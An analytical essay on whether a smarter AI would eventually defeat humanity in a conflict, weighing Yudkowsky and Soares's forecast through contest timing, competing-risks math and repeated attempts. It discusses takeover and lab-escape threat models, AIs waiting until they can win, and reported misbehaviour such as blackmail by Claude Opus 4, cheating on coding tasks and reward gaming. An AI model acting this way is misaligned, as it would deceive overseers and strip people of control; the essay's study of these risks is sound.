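# Would a smarter AI eventually win? Judging the forecast when timing decides the contest

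## The claim that a smarter AI would eventually win

Artificial intelligence may one day be far more capable than the people who build it. Some researchers infer from this that if AI and humanity ever came into conflict, the AI would eventually win. That inference is the eventual-advantage claim. Those who make it usually add that they can't say how the AI would win, and that their forecast doesn't depend on knowing how.

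Its best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. Stuart Russell, who wrote the most widely used textbook on AI, has argued something similar, comparing the world to a larger chess board on which machines may someday make better moves than people. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) quotes his conclusion that "at some point we will lose".

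The opponent in these arguments is usually a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares use the term for an AI that is smarter than any living human and smarter than humanity collectively, one that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, without the comparison to humanity collectively. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition is more demanding and suits a question about humanity as a whole.

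A second assumption is that the AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those of the people it should serve. Whether a superintelligence would be misaligned is a large, separate dispute, but we can ask who would win without settling it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that try to overthrow them, and then considers what would follow. Under that assumption, the AI's motive matters only if it affects when the conflict happens.

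### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

The reasoning behind the claim is older than the book. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked what he believes when he believes that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a better player than an ordinary grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G. The question is puzzling because Yudkowsky does not play well enough to tell their moves apart. If he had to guess either man's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, and he would give the same answer for both.

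He answers that the belief is about how the game will end. Every possible final position is a win for Kasparov, a draw, or a win for Mr. G. Someone who thinks Kasparov is stronger puts more probability on the positions where Kasparov wins, and the game can then prove that belief wrong.

This is an odd way to predict something. An astronomer predicts where the planets will be by starting from where they are now and running a model forward. Some simple problems have a shortcut. If a coin on a table shows heads and turns over once a minute, we can work out that it will show heads again after a hundred minutes without picturing each turn. But the same rule also gives the right face for minute 37, whereas Yudkowsky's knowledge of Kasparov predicts the result and is close to useless for predicting anything before it.

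In his other example, a friend in an unfamiliar city offers to drive him to the airport. Yudkowsky cannot predict which way the car will go at each junction, yet he is confident that it will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of town. He does need to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. One commenter under the essay thought there was nothing mysterious in this. A thermostat set to 20°C switches the heating on and off depending on the weather, so it is easy to predict the room's temperature but hard to predict when the heating will be on.

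Writers in Yudkowsky's circle later named the general idea after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. *Vingean uncertainty* describes how observers of a sufficiently intelligent program become less sure of its exact actions and surer of the final outcome. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why the two go together. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play at least as well by making those moves, so a stronger player must be partly unpredictable to a weaker one. People who hold the eventual-advantage claim therefore expect to be unable to describe the winning plan, and are unmoved when a critic points out that they can't.

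### Hard calls and easy calls

Yudkowsky and Soares open their book with a more general version of this idea. Some facts about the future are "hard calls", which depend on details nobody can know in advance, and others are "easy calls". Quirk quotes two of their examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. Because nobody can predict which lottery numbers a person will pick or which will be drawn, we can confidently predict that the ticket will lose. An ice cube dropped into a glass of hot water will certainly melt, even though nobody can predict where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later. They write that "pathways are harder to predict than endpoints", a line quoted in *Book Review*, a long commentary on the book.

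They decline to predict a good deal. Adler, in a review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the hard calls: when superintelligence will arrive, what technical method will produce it, and what steps it would take to outwit people. The easy call, in their view, is what happens if somebody builds it with anything like present methods. They accept that even an easy call can be wrong, and the book mentions Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

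The chapter on the conflict itself, "We'd Lose", treats whether a superintelligence could defeat humanity as "a very easy call" and how it would do so as a hard one. The chapter's best guess is technology that people did not know was possible, as guns were to the Aztecs. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the most vivid of the book's comparisons: "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military". In a March 2023 essay for TIME, Yudkowsky had forecast "a total loss" for humanity and used similar metaphors: a ten-year-old playing against the chess program Stockfish 15, and the 11th century fighting the 21st.

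Speed of invention puts the AI in the position of the later army. MIRI ask the reader to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal human speed. Such a nation would do almost two centuries of thinking each week. MIRI concede that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. They still expect a superintelligence to gain a "decisive strategic advantage" very quickly, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else despite resistance.

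Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI far short of superintelligence might be able to win. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the fictional story in the middle of the book suggests that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would outcompete people. It could copy itself almost instantly, while humans need twenty years to raise an adult, and it would never have to sleep. If that is right, an AI could win before anyone builds a superintelligence.

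### Forecasting that, when and how

An easy prediction of this sort is an occurrence forecast, which is a forecast that an event will happen, without saying when or how. An example is "That old boiler is going to break down." "It will break down this winter" is a forecast of the date, and "the pump will fail" is a forecast of the mechanism. A landlord can be sure that the boiler will break down and have no opinion about when or how.

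The landlord may also replace the boiler in October, while it still works. Then the old boiler never breaks down in the house, however bad its condition was. The replacement is a competing event, which is an event that prevents the forecast event from ever happening if it happens first.

In technology too, dates are harder to predict than outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is fairly easy to see that the laws of physics permit some device and that someone will therefore build it eventually, but much harder to say in what year. Past predictions of AI's arrival support their view. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reviewed these predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* and found support for the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. They also found that no category of forecaster stood out from the rest.

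Forecasts that an event will happen at all have failed in three known ways. Sometimes something the forecaster never thought of prevents the event. Sometimes growth levels off before it reaches the point where the event would happen, and Adler notes that the book's argument no longer holds if AI progress tapers out short of superintelligence. And sometimes people believe the warning and act on it, so the danger passes. Quirk thinks this happened with the forecasts that nuclear war would destroy everything within decades.

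Yudkowsky and Soares would be glad for their forecast to fail in the last of these ways. AI Frontiers points out that they put the "if" in their title on purpose, and they cite the Cold War and damage to the ozone layer as dangers that humanity dealt with. A response might begin with a warning incident, meaning a harmful or unauthorised act by an AI that people notice and that falls short of catastrophe. But Transformer's *Book Review* reports that Yudkowsky and Soares think there might be no "warning shot" before superintelligence.

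### What chess supplies and a real conflict lacks

Chess is where the inference from skill to victory works best, and it works there because of the way the game is set up.

First, everybody knows what the players in a chess game want. Yudkowsky says he can predict the result only because he knows Kasparov's goal; if Kasparov were secretly trying to lose, his strength would be a reason to predict a loss. The forecast about AI assumes the goal by supposing that the AI attempts a takeover, which means trying to put itself permanently beyond human control and in control of what humans depend on. MIRI considers this a modest assumption, because resources and control are useful for almost any goal an AI might have.

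The players also begin with the same sixteen pieces each, so that little apart from skill separates them. Humanity would begin a real conflict in possession of the armies, the power stations and the buildings that house the AI's own computers. (Chess does have unequal starts, in handicap games where the stronger player gives up a piece, and they allow a rough estimate of what skill is worth against material.)

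A real conflict also differs from chess in having no fixed rules. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice facing a strong chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Nothing in the wider world gives that assurance. MIRI think the lack of fixed rules makes the human position worse than it is in chess, since people could anticipate a hundred kinds of attack from a superintelligence and still miss most of them. The lack of rules also gives humans extra options. For example, somebody would presumably try to unplug the AI, which a chess player isn't allowed to do to an opponent.

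The start time is the most important condition for a forecast. Both players know when a chess game starts, and they play until one wins or they draw. Only how strong each player is during that game counts.

In 1968 David Levy, an International Master (the title below grandmaster), bet that no computer would beat him at chess by 1978. The timeline in *Chess and Informatics* records that he won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 in the final year by 4.5 points to 1.5, though he lost one game. Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, as Arbital's *Deep Blue* notes, and lost the 1997 rematch by 3.5 to 2.5. Someone who said in 1968 that computers would eventually beat the best human players was right, but Levy was also right, because his bet only ran until 1978. If the 1996 match had been the only one, Kasparov would have won the contest even though the machine later became the stronger player.

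A real conflict has no set start time. An AI might make its attempt early, while it is only a little better than people at a few things, or wait for years, or never make one. People might trigger the conflict themselves by trying to shut the AI down. The conflict can also stop before either side wins, or the loser can recover and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about a decisive contest, whose result the loser cannot reverse, which is why they say that humanity gets only one try.

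The comparisons with armies leave out timing because each one fixes the dates in advance. One is between a force from 1825 and a modern army, and another is between the 11th century and the 21st. The chess program in the TIME essay also has a version number. The result of such a meeting is not in doubt, but the cavalry of 1825 only had to fight the armies of its own day.

Two further terms take the date into account. The capability gap is the AI's ability to win minus the defenders' ability to stop it on the same date. It can grow as the AI improves, and it can shrink if the defences improve faster. The win curve is the AI's chance of winning a contest, plotted against the date of the contest. For computers against world champions, the curve was near zero in 1968 and is near certainty now. The eventual-advantage claim is about the far end of such a curve for AI and humanity, whereas the AI's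 chance of winning an earlier contest is the height of the curve on that date.

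## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

"It would eventually win" can mean at least five things, some about what an AI would be able to do and others about what will happen.

| Name | What it claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap reading | With a large enough capability gap, the AI wins | An AI loses a contest although earlier tests gave it a large lead |
| Trend reading | The AI's chance of winning rises with time | AIs do worse each year against that year's defenders |
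| Ability reading | A date will come when the AI could win | Nothing that happens on any particular date |
| Contest reading | The AI will win the first decisive contest | An AI attempts a takeover and suffers a defeat it cannot reverse |
| Deadline reading | The AI will win by a stated date | The date passes and the AI has not won |

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, gave a version of the gap reading on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said that someone with a superintelligence as far above people as people are above ants would "probably have a decisive advantage over all other actors in the world". His claim is about the size of the gap and doesn't include a date.

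The gap reading is true by definition if "large enough" only means "large enough to win", so the gap must be measured independently of the result, for example by testing how well each side breaks into computers or guards them. The contest reading has a similar weakness, because a believer can call a failed AI takeover a warning incident and keep waiting for the real contest. People need to agree on what counts as decisive before any attempt.

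### How the AI could still lose

The gap, trend and ability readings can all be true while the contest reading is false. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an AI would have a 10 percent chance of winning a contest in 2030, a 50 percent chance in 2035 and a 99 percent chance in 2045. One AI makes its attempt in 2030 and fails, and the engineers delete every copy of it. They keep building stronger systems, but the attempt has frightened them into spending the next fifteen years learning to give those systems goals that people can live with. By 2045 the AIs could defeat humanity, but their goals give them no reason to try.

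In this story, the AI lost the only contest that took place, even though a large enough gap would bring victory, its chance of winning rose throughout, and the date when AI could win arrived.

The contest reading therefore requires a further premise about timing. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes one from Yudkowsky and Soares. They distinguish a "before", when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people changing its goals, from an "after", when any attempt it made would succeed. If no AI makes a serious attempt in the "before", the first decisive contest comes in the "after" and the AI wins it.

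S.K., a forum user who replied point by point to the essay by Barnett and colleagues, argues that AIs may not bother trying to escape or take over unless they know they can succeed. This reasoning applies to an AI that can judge its own chances and is free to wait, but people could force it to decide before it was ready.

### What "if anyone builds it" commits its authors to

"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is a conditional forecast. It commits Yudkowsky and Soares to a very high chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone if it existed, but not to any particular chance that someone will build one. As Adler points out, they do not even argue that one will be built soon. To get an unconditional forecast, one has to multiply the chance that superintelligence will ever exist by the chance that it would then kill everyone. Someone who puts these at 40 percent and 95 percent puts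 the chance that superintelligence will kill everyone at 38 percent.

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport complains that Yudkowsky skips the first of those numbers. He compares Yudkowsky to a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The other scientists would interrupt to ask why the speaker is so sure that anyone can clone one. But the speaker could be right about the fences even if nobody ever clones a dinosaur, so Newport's objection isn't evidence against the conditional itself. It does matter to anyone deciding how much money and effort to spend on protection against superintelligence.

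Other versions of the claim are almost unconditional. The essay on the website Keep The Future Human forecasts that "we will lose control of" powerful AI, but it adds the qualifier "on our present course", which leaves room for people to change course.

Yudkowsky and Soares want people to do that. They argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, that any country which understood the threat would want to sign a treaty against building superintelligence and help enforce it. If such a treaty held, nobody would find out whether the conditional forecast was right. People usually call off a bet on a conditional when the condition fails, and it is awkward to score a forecaster who helped make it fail.

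Yudkowsky and Soares's condition, that somebody builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, also needs to be precise. If somebody built one and everyone lived, a defender could answer that the methods had not been like present ones. To prevent that, the forecaster has to describe the methods beforehand in enough detail for a critic to recognise them.

### Why "eventually" is safe and a date is not

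The ability reading sets no deadline, so events could confirm it but never refute it. Suppose somebody says in 2026 that AI will one day be able to defeat humanity. If it can't do so in 2036, the forecaster can answer "not yet", and can give the same answer in 2126. By contrast, a single event could refute the forecast that AI will *never* be able to win, but no number of years without such an event would prove it.

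Each year that passes without AI winning is evidence against the forecast if the forecaster attaches odds to dates. Suppose we give even odds to two views. On the first, AI never wins. On the second, it eventually wins, with an 80 percent chance that it does so by 2040. If people are still in charge when 2040 ends, the probability of the second view falls from 50 percent to about 17 percent. We can't do this calculation for a forecaster who won't name any dates, because we don't know how likely AI was to have won by then if their view is right.

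*The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, an older discussion on the forum LessWrong, raised the same question. It criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes several separate routes to disaster. Each new route can only add to the total probability, and a critic can show that a route is less likely without ruling it out. One participant, Donald Hobson, thought this way of talking about falsification was confused. In Bayesian probability theory, where people revise the probability of a claim as evidence arrives, nothing has a probability of exactly 0 or 1. On that view, a critic should ask how much the evidence has changed the odds.

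Once a stated deadline has passed, a forecaster can no longer defend the forecast by saying "not yet". In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code within three to six months. In the discussion of *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of such forecasts on LessWrong, an evaluation as of September 2025 reads "False in the relevant sense". A reader asked whether Amodei had just meant the number of lines, a natural measure of code. The reply was that counting lines would be uninteresting, because a script can easily generate a great many of them. So even though Amodei had given a deadline and a percentage, people could still disagree about what to count.

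Other entries in *2025 in AI predictions* vary in how easily they can be checked. The researcher Davidad guessed that by December 2026 the "RSI loop on algorithms will probably be closed". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes AI better. The deadline is clear, but two reasonable people could look at the same laboratory and disagree about whether its loop had closed. A forecaster called Teortaxes predicted that at least one Chinese company would credibly show off hundreds of robots within a week of the Spring Festival Gala on 16 February 2026, which viewers could more or less check by counting the robots.

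Yudkowsky and Soares give no date because they think nobody can know it. A date can also backfire. If they named 2032 and the year passed without disaster, many people would decide that the danger was over. They could still give odds for several years, which would carry less of that risk than a single date and be more informative than "eventually".

### The charge that nothing could refute the theory

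In their November 2025 essay, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory with evidence behind it. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask them to produce a hostile superintelligence. But they write that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it yields "no testable predictions about earlier systems" and only makes predictions about future superintelligence.

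Barnett and colleagues also think that the evidence we have points the other way. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, we could conclude that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. The colleague could be, but nobody should believe it without some specific sign of a plot.

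In their book's online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour by existing AI systems, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and regular cheating on coding tasks by the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They say the list looks just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues think the same behaviour looks distinctly human. Both sides claim the list as support, which suggests that neither said clearly enough in advance what it expected to see. S.K. describes the obsession with spirals that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed, which is not on the list, as an alien drive that people struggle to explain.

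Most of this dispute is about what AIs will want. The eventual-advantage claim assumes the conflict, but we can challenge it in the same way, by asking whether it implies anything about next year's AIs that we could check next year.

### End states, paths and rivals

The usual defence is that a claim about an end state need not predict the path. No physicist can tell you whether a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay in the next second or in five minutes. But it will almost certainly decay within the hour, since its chance of surviving that long is about one in a billion billion.

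That example also supports the critics. The physicist who is so sure about the hour also expects about half of any large sample to decay in the first minute, so anyone can test the theory in that time. Climate scientists who forecast the climate of 2100 also forecast the climate of 2040, even though they cannot predict the weather for a day next spring. People who know an end state can usually predict something about the way there, and it is fair to ask Yudkowsky and Soares for such a prediction.

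Claims about what is possible are an exception. Leonardo da Vinci could infer from birds that people might one day build a flying machine, without forecasting any of the steps in between. The ability reading rests on a similar inference from what physics allows and what human brains already do. It can be well founded even though it offers nothing to check in the meantime. But the contest reading needs more support than this inference can provide, just as Leonardo could not have predicted from birds who would win the first air battle.

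A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replied more boldly that if there are good reasons to expect a danger only in very capable systems, its absence from today's systems does not refute the theory, and that an argument from logic deserves an answer on its own terms. S.K. adds that no known AI could survive without people or take over the world, so an attempt would gain it nothing. This explains well why all those daily conversations are peaceful, but it also means that they are no evidence *for* the theory, since they would be just as peaceful if the theory were false.

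Another reply is that the charge of unfalsifiability may apply equally to the opposite view. Yudkowsky and Soares expect next year's AIs to be more capable and mostly well behaved, and so does somebody who expects AI to become superintelligent and stay harmless. If nothing that happens before a crisis could distinguish the two views, they are equally untestable, and supporters of the reassuring one gain nothing by calling the other unfalsifiable. They have to argue about which view was more likely to begin with.

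Barnett and colleagues' forecast is somewhat easier to check, though, because it covers the years in between. They expect AIs to pass through a stage in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, much as Microsoft can today. They expect engineers to find and fix problems during that stage, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If the fixes stopped working, people could see that this forecast was failing while the AIs were still too weak to win.

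One sceptic on the forum went further, putting the chance that a single AI will have more power than all other AIs and humans combined within ten years at under 0.001 percent. He called the figure a guess, but he offered bets of up to $10,000 against short AI timelines or what they supposedly imply. Someone who won a bet on humanity's defeat could not collect, so the sceptic can pay first, and the other side repays a larger sum if the deadline passes without that defeat.

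Past predictions count for a theory only if its rivals expected something different. Another commenter used this test to argue that Yudkowsky and MIRI deserve no credit for foreseeing how modern AIs misbehave. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles and kept collecting the reward. People in the field knew about this kind of failure years before MIRI existed.

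The charge that the claim cannot be refuted applies to some readings more than others. It is wrong about the trend reading, because testers can set each year's AIs against that year's defenders and see who does better. It is partly wrong about the gap reading, because games and simulated attacks can test modest gaps, though not the enormous one that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. It is right about the ability reading, but that does not make the claim unlikely.

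The contest reading is the most open to the charge of being untestable, since the only direct test of it is the contest itself. There is one indirect test: its defenders rely on AIs holding back until they can win, so a serious attempt by an AI too weak to succeed would count against them. The deadline reading avoids the charge completely, but Yudkowsky and Soares decline to make that claim.

### A template

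A forecaster who wants other people to be able to check the claim should settle four things in advance:

- **Event:** an AI makes a takeover attempt, and the loser cannot reverse the result.
- **Condition:** before 2045, somebody builds an AI that meets a published description. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* contains a good model for one. The AI it describes works through a computer with more skill than the most capable humans, carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, and can run as millions of copies.
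- **Deadline:** ten years after an AI first meets that description. Counting from the condition spares the forecaster from having to guess when superintelligence will arrive.
- **What counts as winning:** for a full year, no government or company can shut the AI down or change its goals, and it controls the electricity, food supply and communications of most of the world's people.

The forecaster then adds a probability, say 90 percent. If nobody builds such an AI before 2045, the forecast is void. If somebody does and ten years pass without an AI victory, the forecaster has lost, even if a stronger AI appears in year eleven.

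Someone who wants to forecast who would win, but not whether there would be a fight, can make the takeover attempt a condition of the forecast instead of part of the predicted event. The forecast would then be void if ten years passed without an attempt, but an AI that tried and lost for good would still count against it.

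## Working out who wins when the date is uncertain

Nobody knows when AI and humanity would fight, if they ever did, but we can still work out who would probably win. To do this, we need the chance that the contest falls in each period and the AI's chance of winning a contest in that period. The numbers in the worked examples illustrate the method and are not estimates.

### One contest with an uncertain date

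Suppose an AI would have a 5 percent chance of winning a contest held in an early period, a 50 percent chance in a middle period and a 95 percent chance in a late one. These chances form a win curve with three points, though a real curve might climb smoothly or jump. The curve ends near certainty, so people who hold the eventual-advantage claim have little reason to object to it.

Suppose also that there will be exactly one decisive contest, with an 80 percent chance of coming early, 15 percent in the middle and 5 percent late. The chance that the contest comes early and the AI wins it is 80 percent of 5 percent, or 4 percent. The same multiplication gives 7.5 percent for a win in the middle period and 4.75 percent for a late one. Only one of these three wins can happen, so the AI's overall chance is their sum, about 16 percent.

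| Chance that the contest is early / middle / late | AI wins early | AI wins in the middle | AI wins late | AI's overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 4% | 7.5% | 4.75% | 16% |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 3% | 15% | 9.5% | 28% |
| 5 / 15 / 80 | 0.25% | 7.5% | 76% | 84% |

The AI's abilities are the same in every row. Two people could agree completely about how capable AI will be in each period, yet one could give it a 16 percent chance of winning and the other 84 percent.

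Suppose we raise a superintelligence's chance of winning a late contest from 95 to 99.9 percent. In the first row, this raises the AI's overall chance by only a quarter of a percentage point, because the contest there probably won't be late. Moving ten points of probability from early to late in the same row would raise it by nine points. Comparing the cavalry of 1825 with a modern army is an argument about late contests, so it mostly matters to people who already expect the contest to be late.

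The chances in each row add up to 100 percent because the example assumes that a contest takes place. If there were a 40 percent chance that no contest ever took place, the lowest total would fall from 16 to 10 percent and the highest from 84 to 50.

The 5 percent must also be the AI's chance of winning the early contests that actually happen. If AIs attack early only when they have found an unusual weakness, they will win more of these contests than their general ability suggests. If the early attackers are mostly overconfident, they will win fewer. So whatever changes the date of a contest can also change the AI's chance of winning it.

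### Events that close the question

A competing event could rule out an AI victory, just as the landlord's new boiler ruled out a breakdown of the old one.

Suppose that each year, at constant rates, there is a 2 percent chance that AI wins and a 3 percent chance of an event that ends the contest in humanity's favour. The combined rate is 5 percent a year, and the AI accounts for two fifths of it. The AI therefore has a 40 percent chance of winning, even with unlimited time.

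Medical statisticians often deal with this problem, because a patient who dies of a heart attack can't go on to die of cancer. Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, give the formula for two events with constant rates. If *a* is the yearly rate of the event we care about and *b* is the rate of its rival, the chance that the first event has happened within *t* years is:

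a/(a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)t))

The first part is the AI's share, which stays at 40 percent. The second part is the chance that either event has happened yet, which approaches 1 as the years pass. The statistics tutorial *Bayesian survival analysis with BUGS* (2020) makes the general point that, with competing causes, the chance of failing from one particular cause does not reach 1 even over unlimited time.

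| Years from now | AI has won, if a closing event can come first | AI has won, if nothing can close the question |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 18% |
| 20 | 25% | 33% |
| 50 | 37% | 63% |
| 100 | 40% | 86% |
| 200 | 40% | 98% |

People who argue that AI must win eventually because it has some chance every year are relying on the right-hand column. The two columns are nearly the same in the first decade, so the mistake is easy to miss in a short-term forecast, but it is serious in a forecast without a deadline.

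Medical researchers make this mistake too. When Koller and colleagues reviewed 50 studies from leading medical journals, they found problems with competing risks in 35 of them. The most common was treating patients who died of something else as if they had dropped out of the study, which overestimates the risk. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, a tutorial for researchers who use patient records, explains that a patient who drops out may still develop the disease later, unrecorded, while a patient who has died cannot.

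A three-year ban on training stronger AI interrupts the danger, but an AI could still win in the fourth year, so the ban is like a participant dropping out of a study. The 3 percent should include only events that rule out a later AI victory.

If people halved the AI's rate to 1 percent a year, its eventual chance of winning would fall from 40 to 25 percent. Doubling the closing rate to 6 percent would have the same effect. But if a general slowdown halved both rates, the AI's chance would stay at 40 percent and the average wait for an outcome would double. Slowing AI down lowers its eventual chance only if the closing rate falls by a smaller proportion.

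The AI's chance of winning if nobody ever closed the question depends on why nobody closed it. Koller and colleagues call this kind of situation "a virtual world where competing events do not exist", and they warn that questions about it have no single answer. In a world without deaths from lung cancer, for example, how long people lived would depend on how the deaths had stopped. A new drug would not affect other diseases, whereas if everyone gave up smoking, there would be less heart disease as well. Similarly, people might never close the question about AI because they had stopped caring about safety, which would probably raise the AI's yearly chance, or because AI research had collapsed, which would lower it.

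### Several attempts in a row

The analysis so far covers only a single contest that settles the matter. Believers in an eventual AI victory can reply that an AI that fails may not be the last to try, and this is the best support for their claim.

Suppose there is one attempt in each of the three periods, the win curve is the same, and a failed attempt doesn't affect later ones. Humanity has to win all three times, and the chance of that is 95 percent of 50 percent of 5 percent, or about 2.4 percent. The AI therefore wins about 98 percent of the time. The first attempt is certain to be early in this example, and if it were the only one, the AI's chance would be 5 percent.

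With enough attempts, AI would not have to improve to win. If every attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 50 percent on the fourteenth attempt and 95 percent on the fifty-ninth.

Yudkowsky compares humanity's position to gambler's ruin, in which somebody who keeps staking everything eventually has nothing left to bet. His main historical example in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began in 1929 to stop a German invasion. The French expected an army to take at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest. The Germans crossed it faster, and France fell in 1940. Yudkowsky imagines a French official saying that the war can't depend on a single try because French and German soldiers will fight many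 times. The official is right that there would be many battles, and France could recover from losing some of them, but it had no second chance at the campaign as a whole.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees with part of this in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He writes that if you never want a certain failure to happen, you have to avoid it on the first try, and on the second and the third. But he points out that people can learn from failures that don't destroy them, which might include takeover attempts by AIs that people catch.

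If people learn from a failed attempt, the odds of the next one change. Suppose each failure has a 50 percent chance of ending the danger for good. The AI still wins on the first attempt 5 percent of the time. To win on the second, it must fail the first (95 percent), the danger must remain (50 percent), and the second attempt must succeed (50 percent), which comes to about 24 percent. The third attempt adds about 11 percent, for a total of about 40 percent.

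This total depends heavily on how often a failure ends the danger. If 10 percent of failures do, the AI's chance of winning is 84 percent. If 90 percent do, its chance is 10 percent.

Yudkowsky and Soares would choose a low number. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website from August 2025, they compare a possible AI disaster to COVID. The pandemic gave governments an obvious reason to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, since nobody could rule out a laboratory leak, but most of this research continued. They contrast this with NASA's response to the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood their rocket well enough to trace the probable cause, and six of the next seven missions sent to land on the moon landed there. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies understand their systems far too poorly to do the same.

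According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, both sides accept that people can learn something from weaker AIs, and the real disagreement is over how much of it would still apply to an AI that could win. If little of it would, people could stop an AI's early attempt and be hardly better prepared for a late one.

The time between attempts also matters. Carlsmith imagines one AI escaping from its laboratory and a second escaping somewhere else. People may have regained full control before the second escape if it comes six months later, but if it comes within a few days, they have to deal with both at once. Three attempts in a week would leave defenders very little time to learn, so the 98 percent calculation would be closer to the truth than the 40 percent one, provided that the AI's chances rose as steeply within that week.

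People have made the same argument about nuclear war. In 1960, the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow said that nuclear war within ten years was "a mathematical certainty". Campaigners often compare the risk to tossing a coin ten times, which is almost sure to produce heads at least once. In *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?* (2022), the political scientist Joseph Nye replies that political crises, unlike coin tosses, affect each other. He thinks nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had come so close in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

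### Why an AI victory counts for more

The AI had a 5 percent chance of winning when the first attempt decided the contest, and a 98 percent chance when it could try again after losing. Its abilities were the same in both calculations. In the second, people could not try again after losing.

The eventual-advantage claim therefore rests on an asymmetry: an AI victory is final and a human victory is not.

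The first half of this is fairly secure. A takeover attempt aims at permanent control, and if it kills everyone, nobody is left to reverse it. Even the fall of France was less final, because Allied armies freed the country in 1944, and humanity has no outside allies to free it.

Many human victories are temporary, though not all. If engineers stop an AI and delete every copy, other people may still know how to build one. Nye says that knowledge of nuclear weapons "cannot be abolished". France defeated Germany in 1918, and that victory lasted 22 years.

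### What could make a human victory final

A human victory would be final if the danger never came back, and could be nearly final if the danger kept shrinking. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) work out the condition for this in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economics paper about technologies that could destroy civilisation. Humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely if the risk added up over all future time is finite, and no chance if it is infinite.

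A constant yearly risk, however small, adds up without limit, so the event becomes almost certain given enough time. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has studied nuclear risk, estimated that nuclear deterrence has roughly a 1 percent chance of failing each year. If that risk never changed, the chance of at least one failure would be 63 percent after a century and 99 percent after about 460 years.

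Nye quotes a different calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. The yearly risk also starts at 1 percent, but each year it falls to 80 percent of the previous year's risk. Although the yearly risk never reaches zero, the total risk for all time is 5 percent.

Even a risk that falls every year makes disaster certain if it falls too slowly. Suppose it is 2 percent in the first year, then a half, a third and a quarter of that in the next three years, and so on. The yearly risk approaches zero, but the total grows without limit, so disaster eventually happens. If the risk instead fell to a quarter of its first-year level in the second year, a ninth in the third, and so on, the total for all time would be only about 3.3 percent.

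A limit on risk can therefore help for a while without making anyone safe in the long run. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested limiting the existential risk from each leading AI company to 1 percent a month. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of such limits, Gan (2026) calculates that 1 percent a month comes to about 11 percent over a year. Over 30 months, the longest development period the model covers, the total would be about 26 percent. If one company stayed at the limit for ten years, it would be about 70 percent.

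Whether people could reduce the risk fast enough is uncertain. In Gan's main scenario, the most capable AI would be about 57 times more dangerous than the limit allows if nobody had done any safety research. Reducing the danger to the limit would take at least 17 months, even if a laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety. But Gan fitted the speed of safety research to the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the risk.

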